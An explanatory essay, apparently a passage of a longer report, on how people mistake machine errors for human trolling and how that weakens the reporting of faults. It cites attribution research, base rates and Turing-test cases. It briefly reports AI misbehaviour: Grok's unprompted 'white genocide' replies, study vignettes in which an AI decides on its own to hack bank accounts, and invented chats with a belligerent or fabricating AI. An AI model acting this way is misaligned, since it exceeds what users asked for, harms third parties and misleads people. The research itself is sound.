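# When people read machine errors as human motives, and what that does to oversight

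## The two judgements people make when something goes wrong online

When a program mistakenly posts an insult or fills in a form with nonsense online, the people affected often conclude that someone is deliberately trolling, attacking or cheating them. This is a *misattribution*, a wrong judgement about who or what produced an act, or about why. Psychologists were studying how people read motives into behaviour by the 1940s. The subject has become a practical concern since language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to text) began writing a good share of what people read online. If everyone who sees a fault thinks it is a prank, the people who could fix it may never hear of it.

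In an invented case, someone on a gardening forum asks when to prune a pear tree. Although nobody has mentioned buses, an account with an ordinary-looking name replies that people too stupid to read a bus timetable should not have the vote.

Readers of that reply face two questions. Who or what produced it? And did anybody mean it? The word "troll" answers both at once, which makes it easy to forget that they are separate. There are at least four possible explanations:

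| Explanation | What composed the reply | Did anyone mean to offend? | What would stop a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile person | A person | Yes, the writer | A warning or a ban |
| Careless person | A person, who perhaps pasted it into the wrong thread | Not here | Pointing out the slip |
| Faulty machine | Software | No | A repair by whoever runs or built the software |
| Machine deliberately set up to offend | Software | Yes, whoever set it up | Finding that person |

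The last column shows why the distinction matters. A moderator can deal with a hostile person by banning the account, but if faulty software caused the trouble, the ban fixes only one thread, and the same software may keep posting elsewhere.

Even someone who posts a hostile comment may not be a habitual troll. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) gave participants an easy quiz to put them in a good mood or a very hard one to put them in a bad mood, then sent them to the comment section of a political article, where the existing comments were either harmless or abusive. Trolling made up 35% of posts by people in a good mood who saw harmless comments, compared with 68% by people in a bad mood who saw abusive ones. Cheng and colleagues count swearing and personal attacks as trolling and allow that some of it may be unintentional, while other researchers reserve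 the word for people who disrupt communities on purpose. Two readers can therefore agree that the pear-tree reply is trolling and still disagree about whether it was intentional.

### Whose motive it might be

When software is involved, "who did this?" can have several correct answers. The *author* is whoever or whatever composed the message, the *operator* is whoever set the system running, and the *developer* is whoever built the underlying model. The author of the pear-tree reply might be a language model, its operator a bored student who connected the model to a forum account, and its developer a company that has never heard of the forum.

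A motive can lie with the software, its operator or its developer, though whether software can have motives of its own is disputed. To avoid that dispute, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but whose objectives still come from human design and use. Operators and developers are people, or companies made up of people, and they can want to offend. So "a troll did this" can be true of the operator even when it is false of the software.

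In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users of X. According to Newsday (2025), xAI explained that an employee had made an unauthorized change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Users who thought the chatbot was malfunctioning and users who thought somebody was pushing a political line both had a point. The software wrote the sentences, but if xAI's account is right, the purpose came from one person inside the company that built and ran it. That account is hard to check from outside because, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, xAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor how the change worked.

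A *social bot* is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. Researchers have not agreed on a narrower definition. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) collects definitions that range from accounts that imitate people, through accounts that an adversary controls or has hijacked, to any automated account. The term covers both benign and malicious uses. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) lists news aggregation and customer service among the benign ones, and disinformation and political interference among the malicious ones. Many bots on the discussion site Reddit are openly automated, and users rate them by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 accounts from two projects that collect these votes and found more praise than blame, but it warns that covert, malicious bots may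 delete their accounts before collecting the ten votes needed to enter the sample.

An *AI agent* is a language model set up to take actions, such as posting, filling in forms or running code, with little or no step-by-step direction. An agent with a forum account is also a social bot, but its operator is further removed from what it posts and may never have seen the message that caused the offence.

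Authorship can also be a matter of degree. People have models draft or edit text that they then post under their own names, so Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts for AI involvement on a scale from 0 to 1. The person named on such a post is its operator and perhaps the author of some of its sentences.

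When a reader does have to choose between person and machine, they can make a *miss*, which is taking a machine for a person, or a *false alarm*, which is taking a person for a machine. Both terms concern only authorship, so someone who takes a careless person for a hostile one has made neither mistake but has still misattributed the act. A reader can also know that a bot wrote a reply and still read spite into it. This is *anthropomorphism*, the ascription of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Freire and colleagues suspect that knowing one is dealing with a computer may not be enough to prevent it.

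### Reasons and causes

Psychologists use the word *attribution* for the way people work out why others do what they do. Much of their research on it goes back to Fritz Heider, whose main book came out in 1958. Later researchers took his central idea to be a distinction between personal and situational causes. For example, a woman might shout because she is bad-tempered or because her train was late. Malle and Ickes (2000) argue in *Fritz Heider* that he cared most instead about the distinction between what a person brings about intentionally and everything else. The second category includes unintentional things that happen inside a person, such as sadness at the thought of a dead brother.

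The difference matters for the pear tree. Someone who sorts causes into personal and situational will ask whether the account holder is a nasty person or was having a bad day. That is a fair question, and Cheng and colleagues tested it. But asking it assumes that an account holder wrote the thing. Heider's own distinction allows for the possibility that nobody meant anything.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, build on the same distinction. In their theory, people explain intended behaviour by *reasons* and unintended behaviour by *causes*. Their example is a student called Anne, who studied all night because she wanted to do well, and was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Wanting to do well is a reason for the studying, because Anne had it in mind when she chose to study. It is only a cause of the nerves, because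 she didn't choose to be nervous. When people give a reason, they assume that the agent was aware of it and that the act makes sense in light of it.

If they are right, people judge intent early, and that judgement shapes what follows. A reader who has decided that the pear-tree reply was deliberate will look for a reason, such as attention, spite or politics, and reasons are easy to find. A reader who thinks it was an accident will look for a cause, such as a mispasted paragraph or a broken script. When an operator has set up a machine to offend, both kinds of explanation are true, because the operator had a reason and the software's output had a cause.

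This theory has better evidence than the older one, which claimed that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's by character. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 173 studies in which the average effect was close to zero, although the claim did hold for negative events, which are the relevant kind here. Related work describes a *negative agency bias*, a tendency to attribute bad outcomes to someone's influence more than good ones.

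Heider also supplied the best-known demonstration of how readily people see motives. In 1944 he and his student Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost all the viewers described love, fights and power. Malle and Ickes quote Heider's recollection that he planned the film with the big triangle as a bully and the two smaller shapes as lovers or friends. The viewers had therefore recovered a story that Heider put there, although the study is usually taken to show that people project intentions onto anything that moves. They were wrong to think the triangle had motives, but the film did have a meaning, which came from Heider, the operator in the terms above.

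### When "troll" is the better guess

*The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy*, by Walmsley and O'Madagain, starts from Hanlon's razor, the old advice not to attribute to malice what stupidity would explain. The advice is a sound corrective but too strong as a general rule, because malice is sometimes the likelier explanation, and it is possible to work out when.

The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which combines how common each explanation is to begin with (its *base rate*) with how well it predicts what one has just seen. For two rival explanations of a nonsensical post, troll and machine, it says:

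$$\frac{P(\text{troll} \mid \text{nonsense})}{P(\text{machine} \mid \text{nonsense})} = \frac{P(\text{troll})}{P(\text{machine})} \times \frac{P(\text{nonsense} \mid \text{troll})}{P(\text{nonsense} \mid \text{machine})}$$

Suppose, to use invented figures, that machines write 1% of the posts on a forum and trolls write 5%, and that 20% of machine posts and 10% of troll posts are nonsense. Nonsensical machine posts then make up 0.2% of all posts (1% × 20%), and nonsensical troll posts make up 0.5% (5% × 10%). A reader who sees a nonsensical post and guesses that a troll wrote it is reasoning well, because the post is 2.5 times as likely to come from a troll as from a machine. This is true even though a machine post is twice as likely as a troll post to be nonsense.

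If machines write 20% of posts and nothing else changes, nonsensical machine posts rise to 4% of the total while troll posts stay at 0.5%, so a nonsensical post is 8 times likelier to come from a machine than from a troll. The two are equally likely when machines write only 2.5% of posts. A reader who formed the habit of saying "troll" before that point, and kept it, would go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

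This calculation leaves out careless people. In the original version, 94% of posts come from people who aren't trolls. If only one in 200 of those posts is nonsense, they make up 0.47% of all posts, nearly as much nonsense as the trolls produce. A troll is still 2.5 times more likely than a machine to have written a given nonsense post, but the chance that a troll wrote it is only about 43%.

Real base rates are harder to find, and they are changing. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. It counted only fairly long texts to which its detector gave at least a 99% probability, so its figures are deliberately conservative. Machine text was marginal overall, though it peaked at up to 9% in some communities in some months. In the politics community it never passed 1.28% of comments. *The uneven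 rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages across the wider web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 40% for long LinkedIn posts, and *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites one of roughly 20% for bots' share of social media conversation about global events. These percentages measure different things, since a page edited by a model is very different from a bot posting unattended, and none of them can be used directly in the formula. But any sense of the odds that a reader formed in 2022 is certainly out of date.

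People also misjudge how many trolls there are. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess across three studies was about 41%. In Reddit data, the share was 3% under a strict definition of toxicity and 33% under the loosest one Lee and colleagues tried. Someone who replaced the invented 5% above with 40% would think a troll 20 times likelier than a machine at the start, and would still think the two equally likely when machines wrote a fifth of all posts. But the 3% of accounts wrote a third of all content on the site, toxic or otherwise, and participants in the first study guessed that share almost correctly. The formula uses shares of posts, so the mistake about accounts may matter less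 than it seems to.

Some readers have adjusted, perhaps too far. On a Reddit forum where people guess whether images and other media are AI-made, the odds of mistaking an authentic item for an AI-made one grew by about 16% a month, according to figures in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). People on the forum also seemed to miss fewer AI-made items over time. One would expect both changes if people had mainly become more suspicious.

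### Who is left to notice

A wrong guess hardly matters to the person asking about the pear tree, but it may matter more to whoever is responsible for the software. *Oversight* here means the ways people notice, report and correct what a deployed system does wrong. Much of it happens before release, when developers test their systems. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review commissioned by the UK government, notes that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* says the same review recommends incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence. An *incident report* is a record of a system's harmful or unexpected act, sent to someone able to investigate it. Singapore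 AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise has sections on ecosystem monitoring and incident response, and includes "Traceable Identity" among its principles for managing AI agents.

Developers can watch their own systems too. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that after the Grok episode, xAI promised a round-the-clock team to deal with answers its automated systems miss. But Grok was a famous chatbot posting publicly on a network its owner controlled, and its replies had already caused a backlash there. A model that a third party has connected to a gardening forum doesn't have that audience. Its developer may not know the account exists, and its operator may not be reading the posts. The forum's users and moderators may be the only people who see an error, and they have no duty to report it and usually don't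 know whom to tell.

The claim to test is that misattribution weakens this outside part of oversight. A report has to pass through several stages before anyone repairs anything, and it can go astray at the start if the witness thinks there is nothing to repair. People who believe they have met a troll argue, block the account or complain to a moderator. The complaint describes a person's bad manners and goes to someone whose job is disciplining people, so the operator and the developer don't hear about the problem.

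There are reasons to doubt that machine faults are corrected less often or more slowly when people mistake them for malice. A witness who correctly identifies a faulty bot may not report it, in which case mistaking it for a bully would have made no difference. A complaint about a supposed bully can still reach someone able to fix the bot, if the operator reads complaints. And where somebody did set the machine up to offend, "troll" is close to the truth and may be more useful to report than a fault. Testing the claim requires cases that show both what witnesses believed and where their complaints went. The claim fails if faults that people take for malice are corrected about as often, and as fast, as faults that people recognise as faults.

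## Experiments on why bad outcomes are credited to someone's intent

People may blame trolls for machine errors because trolls are common, and the base rates sometimes bear them out. They may also blame someone because the experience was unpleasant, whatever the odds. Psychologists have looked for this influence using money games, gadgets and short written stories. Their results concern three different effects that are easy to confuse. If faulty software wrote the rude reply about pear trees, a reader might be doing any of these:

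- *Taking a machine for a person.* The reader thinks somebody typed the reply.
- *Giving a known machine a mind.* The reader knows that a bot wrote it, and thinks the bot despises people who ask about pears.
- *Blaming a person behind a known machine.* The reader knows that a bot wrote it, and thinks its operator told it to be rude.

Someone who mistakes the bot for a person will complain about a person, while someone who thinks the bot is spiteful still knows there is a bot to complain about. Those who blame the operator may write to the one person who can switch the bot off, even though the operator meant no harm.

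### Bad offers and lost gambles

Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a partner, and neither gets anything if the partner refuses. With $10 to divide, a proposer might offer $5 or only $1. Morewedge's participants judged whether the player making the offers was a human or a computer. They said "human" more often when the offers were unusually bad than when they were unusually good.

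Participants may have had good reason to treat a stingy offer as some evidence of a human partner, because a person who offers $1 keeps $9, while a computer has no use for the money. Morewedge therefore ran a version in which the human partners had no money at stake, and the result was the same. Greed can't explain that, but spite might, since participants could have thought a bored stranger would make a mean offer for fun.

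Two further experiments left less room for such reasoning. Participants took gambles and judged whether another participant had influenced the results. This other participant was impartial, and the gamblers knew that wins and losses were equally likely, but they suspected influence more often after losing. Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with that:

$$\frac{P(\text{person} \mid \text{loss})}{P(\text{chance} \mid \text{loss})} = \frac{P(\text{person})}{P(\text{chance})} \times \frac{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{person})}{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{chance})}$$

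An impartial person produces losses as often as chance does, so the last fraction equals 1, and neither a loss nor a win changes the odds that a person produced the result. Someone who thinks a person is more likely to be responsible for a loss than for a win is treating the unpleasantness of the result as evidence about its source. The gamblers' inference could still be reasonable if they doubted that the other participant was impartial.

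The negative agency bias got its name from these experiments. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, participants credited losses to another person more than wins, whether they had expected to win or to lose. The bias therefore does not seem to come from surprise alone, though bad results are often surprising. In the same piece, Morewedge suggests that people would rather believe somebody intended an outcome than attribute it to chance, and that blaming someone else for a bad outcome is more satisfying than blaming oneself.

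The tendency to credit bad outcomes to intent doesn't seem to come only from victims' self-protection. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) found signs of it in spectators who were probably too young to worry about saving face. They showed 40 six-month-old babies a toy horse struggling to open a box. A mechanical claw helped lift the lid for half the babies and pushed it shut for the other half. The babies then watched the claw reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the experimenters swapped the toys' positions, the claw sometimes reached for the same toy in its new place and sometimes for the other toy. A baby who thinks the claw wants a particular toy should look longer when it reaches for the other one. Only the babies who had seen the claw shut the lid behaved as if it had a goal.

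Hamlin and Baron began with 32 babies and added eight more after looking at the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. If the result holds, a moderator who only reads an insult may share the bias of the person who received it.

Hamlin and Baron also describe an explanation based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Mistaking a snake for a garden hose may be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so it is safer to see too many agents than too few. A forum reader who quarrels with a bot also loses little, but if nobody reports the fault, it harms the people who encounter it next.

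### Gadgets that misbehave

Morewedge's participants had to decide whether a person was involved at all. Other experiments used something that was plainly a machine and measured how much of a mind people attributed to it.

The theory behind these experiments relies on *effectance motivation*, the wish to predict, understand and control one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires is one way to predict what it will do, so people should do this more when a thing puzzles them. In an article from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. Nobody thinks about the car's mind when it starts, he says, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it."

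Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested the idea on computers, gadgets and robots. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes the results. In one study, the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more of a mind they said those computers had. This is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because people who think of their computer as moody may remember its failures better. In three further studies, participants credited unpredictable gadgets and robots with more mental states than predictable ones. Brain scans showed more activity in regions that people use to think about other minds. That activity is consistent with either believing that a gadget has a mind or only imagining that it does.

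Another study in the series tested motivation more directly. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the experimenters offered some of them money for predicting its behaviour. Those participants described the robot in more human terms than the others did. Since the payment changed only how much they wanted to predict the robot's behaviour, this is good evidence that the wish to predict contributes to the effect.

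People also tend to see intent in things they can't control. Waytz describes an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which an electromagnet moved marbles around. People who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as intending anything, while people who couldn't operate it did so significantly more often. Most people who meet a bot online have no control over it either. They see its posts but can't inspect or change its settings.

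This effect is separate from the negative agency bias, because behaviour can be bad or unpredictable without being both. A bot that ends every reply with the same insult is unpleasant but easy to predict. The bias would lead people to suspect a person behind it, while effectance motivation gives them little reason to think it has a mind. A bot that answers a gardening question with an outburst about bus timetables is both rude and baffling, so both effects should apply.

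Attributing a mind to a machine can also make people feel that they understand it. Waytz and colleagues asked participants to write about things such as moving shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock on wheels and a humanoid robot, describing some in human terms and others objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms. Waytz leaves open whether their predictions would be any more accurate. If not, an explanation such as "the bot is being spiteful" might satisfy a user's curiosity without helping anyone find the fault.

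### The worse of two motives

A reader who decides that a person acted deliberately must still decide why. Walmsley and O'Madagain tested whether people assume the worst motive. They gave 323 people a story about someone with a good and a bad motive for the same plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire a computer engineer, both because he needs the work and because she wants him to send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the date of the vote. The engineer refuses to send the messages. She can then give him ordinary maintenance work, which satisfies only the good motive, or hire a hacker to mislead the voters, which satisfies only the bad one.

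Participants predicted what the character would do, rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good), and said what they would prefer to do themselves. Walmsley and O'Madagain used the ratings to separate how bad a motive was from how extreme it was. Extremeness matters because anyone would expect a person to choose ending world hunger over mildly annoying a colleague. Even after accounting for it, the worse participants rated the bad motive relative to the good one, the more likely they were to expect the character to act on the bad one. Walmsley and O'Madagain call this the *worst-motive fallacy*.

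Walmsley and O'Madagain then ran a preregistered replication, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. It used the four original stories and eight new ones, and had 967 participants after they excluded about 41% of the responses, mostly for failed attention checks and repeat entries. The main effect did not replicate when they analysed all twelve stories together. It reappeared when they analysed the original four separately, but that analysis was not in the published plan, and they found no such effect in the new stories.

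Walmsley and O'Madagain argue that the failure to find the effect in new stories does not cast doubt on their original finding. Participants rated the good motives in the new stories as more extreme than the bad ones, which could have cancelled out the bias. But Walmsley and O'Madagain's statistical model already adjusted for extremeness. They rely on that adjustment to argue that extremeness can't explain the effect in the original stories, and it should also have let the effect show in the new ones. It is safer to say that the fallacy appears in some stories and not in others. The original four include one about a man who is considering beating and robbing a pensioner, and it is reasonable to expect the worst of him.

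Participants also expected the characters to act worse than they themselves would prefer to act, and this result did replicate across all the stories. Some of that gap may be self-flattery, since few people will tell a researcher that they would rather mislead voters. But this result is more relevant to someone reading an odd post, because readers have usually posted odd things by accident themselves and may not assume that a stranger did the same.

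Even if the worst-motive effect is solid, it would explain only a late step in how people read motives into machine errors. The stories supply a person and two motives, and participants only choose between them. Before the effect could apply to a faulty bot, a reader must have taken the bot for a person or started thinking about the motives of whoever runs it.

### Blame for a known machine

When people know that a machine is involved, they sometimes blame it more than the person using it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user never suggested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI at 68 for how far it could have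 foreseen the outcome, compared with 38 for the user. If they meant the foresight ratings literally, they were attributing a mind to something they knew was a machine.

Carro and Lagnado then varied who chose the crime and who carried it out. Different groups of participants read each version:

| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 47 | 87 |
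| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 74 | 50 |
| The AI orders the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack accounts | 26 | 94 |

When one party only asked for money, participants put most of the blame on the party that chose to get it by hacking. When one party ordered the crime and the other obeyed, they blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. They also blamed a human more than an AI that did the same thing. An AI that followed the order to hack received a blame rating of 47, while a human who followed it received 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to refuse.

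This complicates the idea that bad outcomes make people think of a person. In the version where only the AI chose to do wrong, participants knew what the user had asked for and blamed the user less than the AI. But they judged very harshly when the story included a human who had knowingly done wrong. A witness who wrongly imagines such a human behind a faulty bot could therefore be very angry at someone who doesn't exist.

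In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added to the story a company that had developed the AI and had either ignored worrying security tests or never run them. Participants judged the developer about equally in both cases and saw it as an important cause of the theft. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Blaming the developer was fair in this story, since a developer can be at fault for a harm it never intended.

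For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts about seven invented chats in which an AI system behaved badly. Participants could say in their own words whom they blamed, and they blamed humans in connection with every chat. Some thought the user had written a poor prompt or should have walked away, and others blamed whoever had programmed the system. One participant said that the AI was "looking out for its best interests" and that this "would come from whoever programmed it". This participant knew the AI was a machine but still attributed a mind to it, and also blamed a person behind it.

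One of the chats resembles the faults that people mistake for trolling. A user asks for help with the structure of a paper, and the AI recommends chaos and contradiction, calling logical consistency "a prison". Banks counted 36 mentions of belligerence, such as arguing, forcing ideas on the user or trying to take over, and 13 of dysfunction, such as being broken or badly trained. One participant found the exchange hard to believe "unless it's been hacked, and then somebody's just having fun", suspecting a human troll despite knowing the chat was with an AI. But participants blamed the user and the programmer less for this chat than for any other. The AI's reply was also defiant in tone, so participants' hostile readings of it don't show that people generally see hostility in nonsense.

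Participants were more forgiving of a chat in which the AI recommended a Hawaiian hotel inside a volcano. Banks counted 19 mentions of untrue or absurd statements with no sign of intent, and seven mentions of deception. Several participants knew that such systems make things up, and some found the exchange funny. People may be less likely to read malice into a kind of machine error they already know. The counts can't establish that, because they come from a small convenience sample and Banks did all the coding herself.

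Findings are mixed on how a robot's apparent independence affects how much people blame it. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, cite an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot described as non-autonomous about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and one described as autonomous almost as much as a human. They also cite a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

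Chicago Booth describes a driving simulator experiment in which some people drove themselves and others rode in a self-driving car called Iris, which spoke in a soothing voice. After a simulated accident, Iris's passengers blamed the car, its engineer and its manufacturer considerably less than the drivers did. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the voice, because the passengers also weren't driving, but it does count against assuming that anthropomorphism always leads to accusations.

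### From games and stories to live systems

Morewedge's players knew that a partner might be a computer, and they had to decide whether it was. People reading a forum usually aren't prompted to do this, and many will never consider that software might have written a post. The experiments may therefore understate how often people take a machine for a person online. On the other hand, an offer of money contains very little information, while a post has a style, a history and sometimes a label saying that a bot wrote it. Turing tests are closer to real life in this respect because judges hold a conversation before deciding, and there too some judges have attributed a program's poor answers to a difficult person.

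The age of the games also matters. In 2009, a student could reasonably think of a computer opponent as dull and rule-following, so a mean offer didn't seem like something it would make. Fluent, rude and erratic text now fits a language model quite well. The same bias could persist and still lead to fewer mistakes, because more people now consider that a machine may have produced the text.

A different weakness is that Carro and Lagnado's stories explicitly described each party's contribution, so participants didn't have to find out whether software was involved or what its user had asked for. Their results are therefore useful for predicting how people react once an investigation is over, but much less so for what a witness will think at the start. They also note that they measured what people say about an imaginary theft, which may differ from what people do after a real one. None of the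 experiments tested whether participants given a faulty system would report it, or to whom.

A bias of this sort would change a reader's guess only when the odds are fairly close. In the invented forum used earlier, a reader who sees nonsense should guess "machine" rather than "troll" once machines write more than 2.5% of posts. If unpleasantness makes the reader double the odds in favour of a troll, the reader will switch only at 5%, and will guess wrong between the two figures. Below 2.5%, "troll" is the better guess anyway, and when machines write a fifth of posts, even the biased reader should say "machine". But a reader who still believes that machines write 1% of posts will say "troll" with or without the bias.

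## Turing tests in which poor answers passed for a difficult person

In a *Turing test*, a judge holds a text conversation and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test in 1950, expected a machine to pass by conversing well, but some programs have passed despite giving poor answers. The people talking to them noticed the poor answers and attributed them to somebody bad-tempered or very young.

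### The quarrel with MGonz

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, an undergraduate at University College Dublin, wrote his own version of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that parodied a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for familiar patterns in each message and turns them into bland questions or remarks. Because a therapist of this kind says little and lets the patient talk, the program can keep a conversation going without understanding it. Sandberg (2014), in *Eugene the Turing test-beating teenbot reveals more about humans than computers*, recalls Weizenbaum's dismay at how many people confided in ELIZA even when they knew it understood nothing. Researchers call this kind of anthropomorphism the *ELIZA effect*.

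*How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes a program that used the same method but was abusive instead of sympathetic. If a message begins with "ok", the program replies that it's not ok at all. If a message begins with "you are", the program picks one of seven retorts and inserts the user's own words, so "you are boring" might produce "i know i am boring dont rub it in". It answers "yes" with "i dont believe it". Other replies depend on lists of words, and the matching is crude enough that "there" counts as a sexual word and "new" as a word about holidays. The program keeps no record of the conversation, so each reply depends only on the latest line.

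His fellow students preferred this to the usual therapist, but they knew it was a program. In February 1989 Humphrys renamed it MGonz and connected it to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities. While he was logged out, MGonz answered his messages. Automatic replies such as "Back in 2 hours" were already common on the network, but people didn't expect one that argued.

On 2 May 1989 someone at Drake University in Iowa, presumably a student, sent Humphrys a message, and Humphrys's chatbot, MGonz, replied. The person at Drake stayed for an hour and a half and grew more and more furious. He soon noticed that the replies repeated. He asked whether two people were using the account, and then whether the "silly sayings" were on some sort of control. He also wrote, "you sound like a goddamn robot that repeats everything." He was right, but he seems to have meant it as an insult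 to Humphrys. By the end he had decided he was talking to a slow typist who stored insults and sent them at the touch of a key. When MGonz swore back at him, he took it as a sign that the man had finally typed something himself.

The user's theory was partly right, because somebody had written the sayings in advance and meant them to be offensive. But he wrongly believed that a person was there choosing among them. MGonz is therefore a poor example of an innocent fault mistaken for malice, since what malice there was came from its operator. The user did misread the program's inability to follow a conversation, which he put down to laziness.

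The insults made that inability hard to see. An irrelevant answer usually suggests that something has gone wrong, but people in a quarrel often ignore what the other person says, and an insult makes sense after almost any line. MGonz asked the user when he had last had sex, and he said yesterday. Later it asked again, because it kept no record of anything he told it. He took the repetition to mean that the other person thought he was lying, protested, and eventually admitted that it had been longer ago.

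The user also gave the conversation the continuity that MGonz lacked. Sex had come up only because he typed the word "there", and MGonz would have dropped the subject at once if he hadn't kept returning to it to defend himself. Even a nonsensical reply could help MGonz pass as a person. When the user demanded that Humphrys type something new, MGonz replied that Paris is a beautiful city, apparently because it treated "new" as a holiday word, and the user remarked that Humphrys had said something different.

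Humphrys thinks that anger and wounded pride kept the user from noticing that he was talking to a machine. Other strong feelings may have the same effect. Humphrys also describes Jenny18, a chatbot from 2001–2 that posed as a woman looking for sexual chat and held some users' attention for a long time. Its creator, Jake Kaufman, told Humphrys that it had 500 ways of saying "Huh?" and "I don't understand", so it could often fail to understand people without sounding like a machine.

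Humphrys gives just as much weight to surprise. Friends who had heard about MGonz in advance played with it for a few minutes and got bored. When other programmers put copies on web pages years later, visitors knew from the start that it was a program. One called it "a rude robot" and another "a defective program". Some still took offence, but at a machine. MGonz was about as rude to these people as to those who didn't know what it was, which suggests that insults alone don't make people believe they are talking to a person, but help sustain that belief once they hold it.

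All this rests heavily on one conversation, which Humphrys saved because it was remarkable. Several other people stumbled on MGonz without warning that spring and backed off immediately, and nobody knows what they thought it was. Humphrys writes in *The Turing Test* that the user at Drake was "convinced he was talking to a human being", and most of what the user typed fits that, but the remark about a robot shows that the idea had at least crossed his mind.

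The case also bears on whether complaints reach anyone who can act on them. The user at Drake believed he was talking to Humphrys and complained at length. His complaints did in effect reach Humphrys, who read the log, but nothing changed because MGonz was doing what Humphrys had built it to do. The university's computing staff might have stopped it, but Humphrys kept a list of them so that MGonz would send them only a standard message. In April, a missing space in the list meant that one of them got MGonz's other replies, which merely baffled him. In December, the university's computer operator asked Humphrys to log off for a backup and got an insult. For most of that year, Humphrys prevented outside oversight by hiding his program, and he would have done so whatever the user at Drake believed.

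### A rude boy of thirteen

The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so its judges didn't have to invent a character to explain its replies, as the user at Drake had to with MGonz. In 2014 it took part in a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. The judges failed to identify it as a machine in 10 of 30 conversations (33%), according to Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015). The university gives the pass mark as 30% and announced that Eugene was the first computer to pass.

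Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, two researchers at Coventry, studied the transcripts of those ten conversations. They put Eugene's success down partly to occasional errors in its English and partly to its habit of changing the subject or answering a question with another question. Eugene could also be quite unpleasant. When one judge asked about its qualifications, it replied, "I'm not gonna tell you." After another said that she was a writer, it offered to read her books "if they ain't too tedious", and added that they probably were. She corrected its grammar and told it that it was a bit rude, but still didn't conclude that she was talking to a machine.

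Eugene declined simple logic problems that it couldn't solve but a real 13-year-old probably could. Declining every puzzle should arouse suspicion, but Sandberg explains that refusals like this worked because sulky teenagers decline things too. The persona lowered the standard Eugene's answers had to meet without improving them, and Sandberg thinks Eugene would have had a harder time posing as a 50-year-old professor.

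Calling this a pass is questionable for several reasons. The 30% mark comes from a prediction in Turing's paper that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the mark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They prefer 50%, the point at which judges do no better than guessing, and Eugene fell well short of that. The sample was also so small that two fewer mistakes by judges would have lowered the result to 27%. Sandberg points out that Turing was offering a thought experiment, which may not tell us much when carried out.

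Some critics also thought the persona was a cheat, because it was there to make judges forgive bad grammar and ignorance. That is a serious objection if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but it matters less here because this section is about the judges' willingness to forgive. On a real forum, people who get a strange reply will often assume the writer is young or has poor English, even when no programmer has suggested it.

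### ELIZA among the language models

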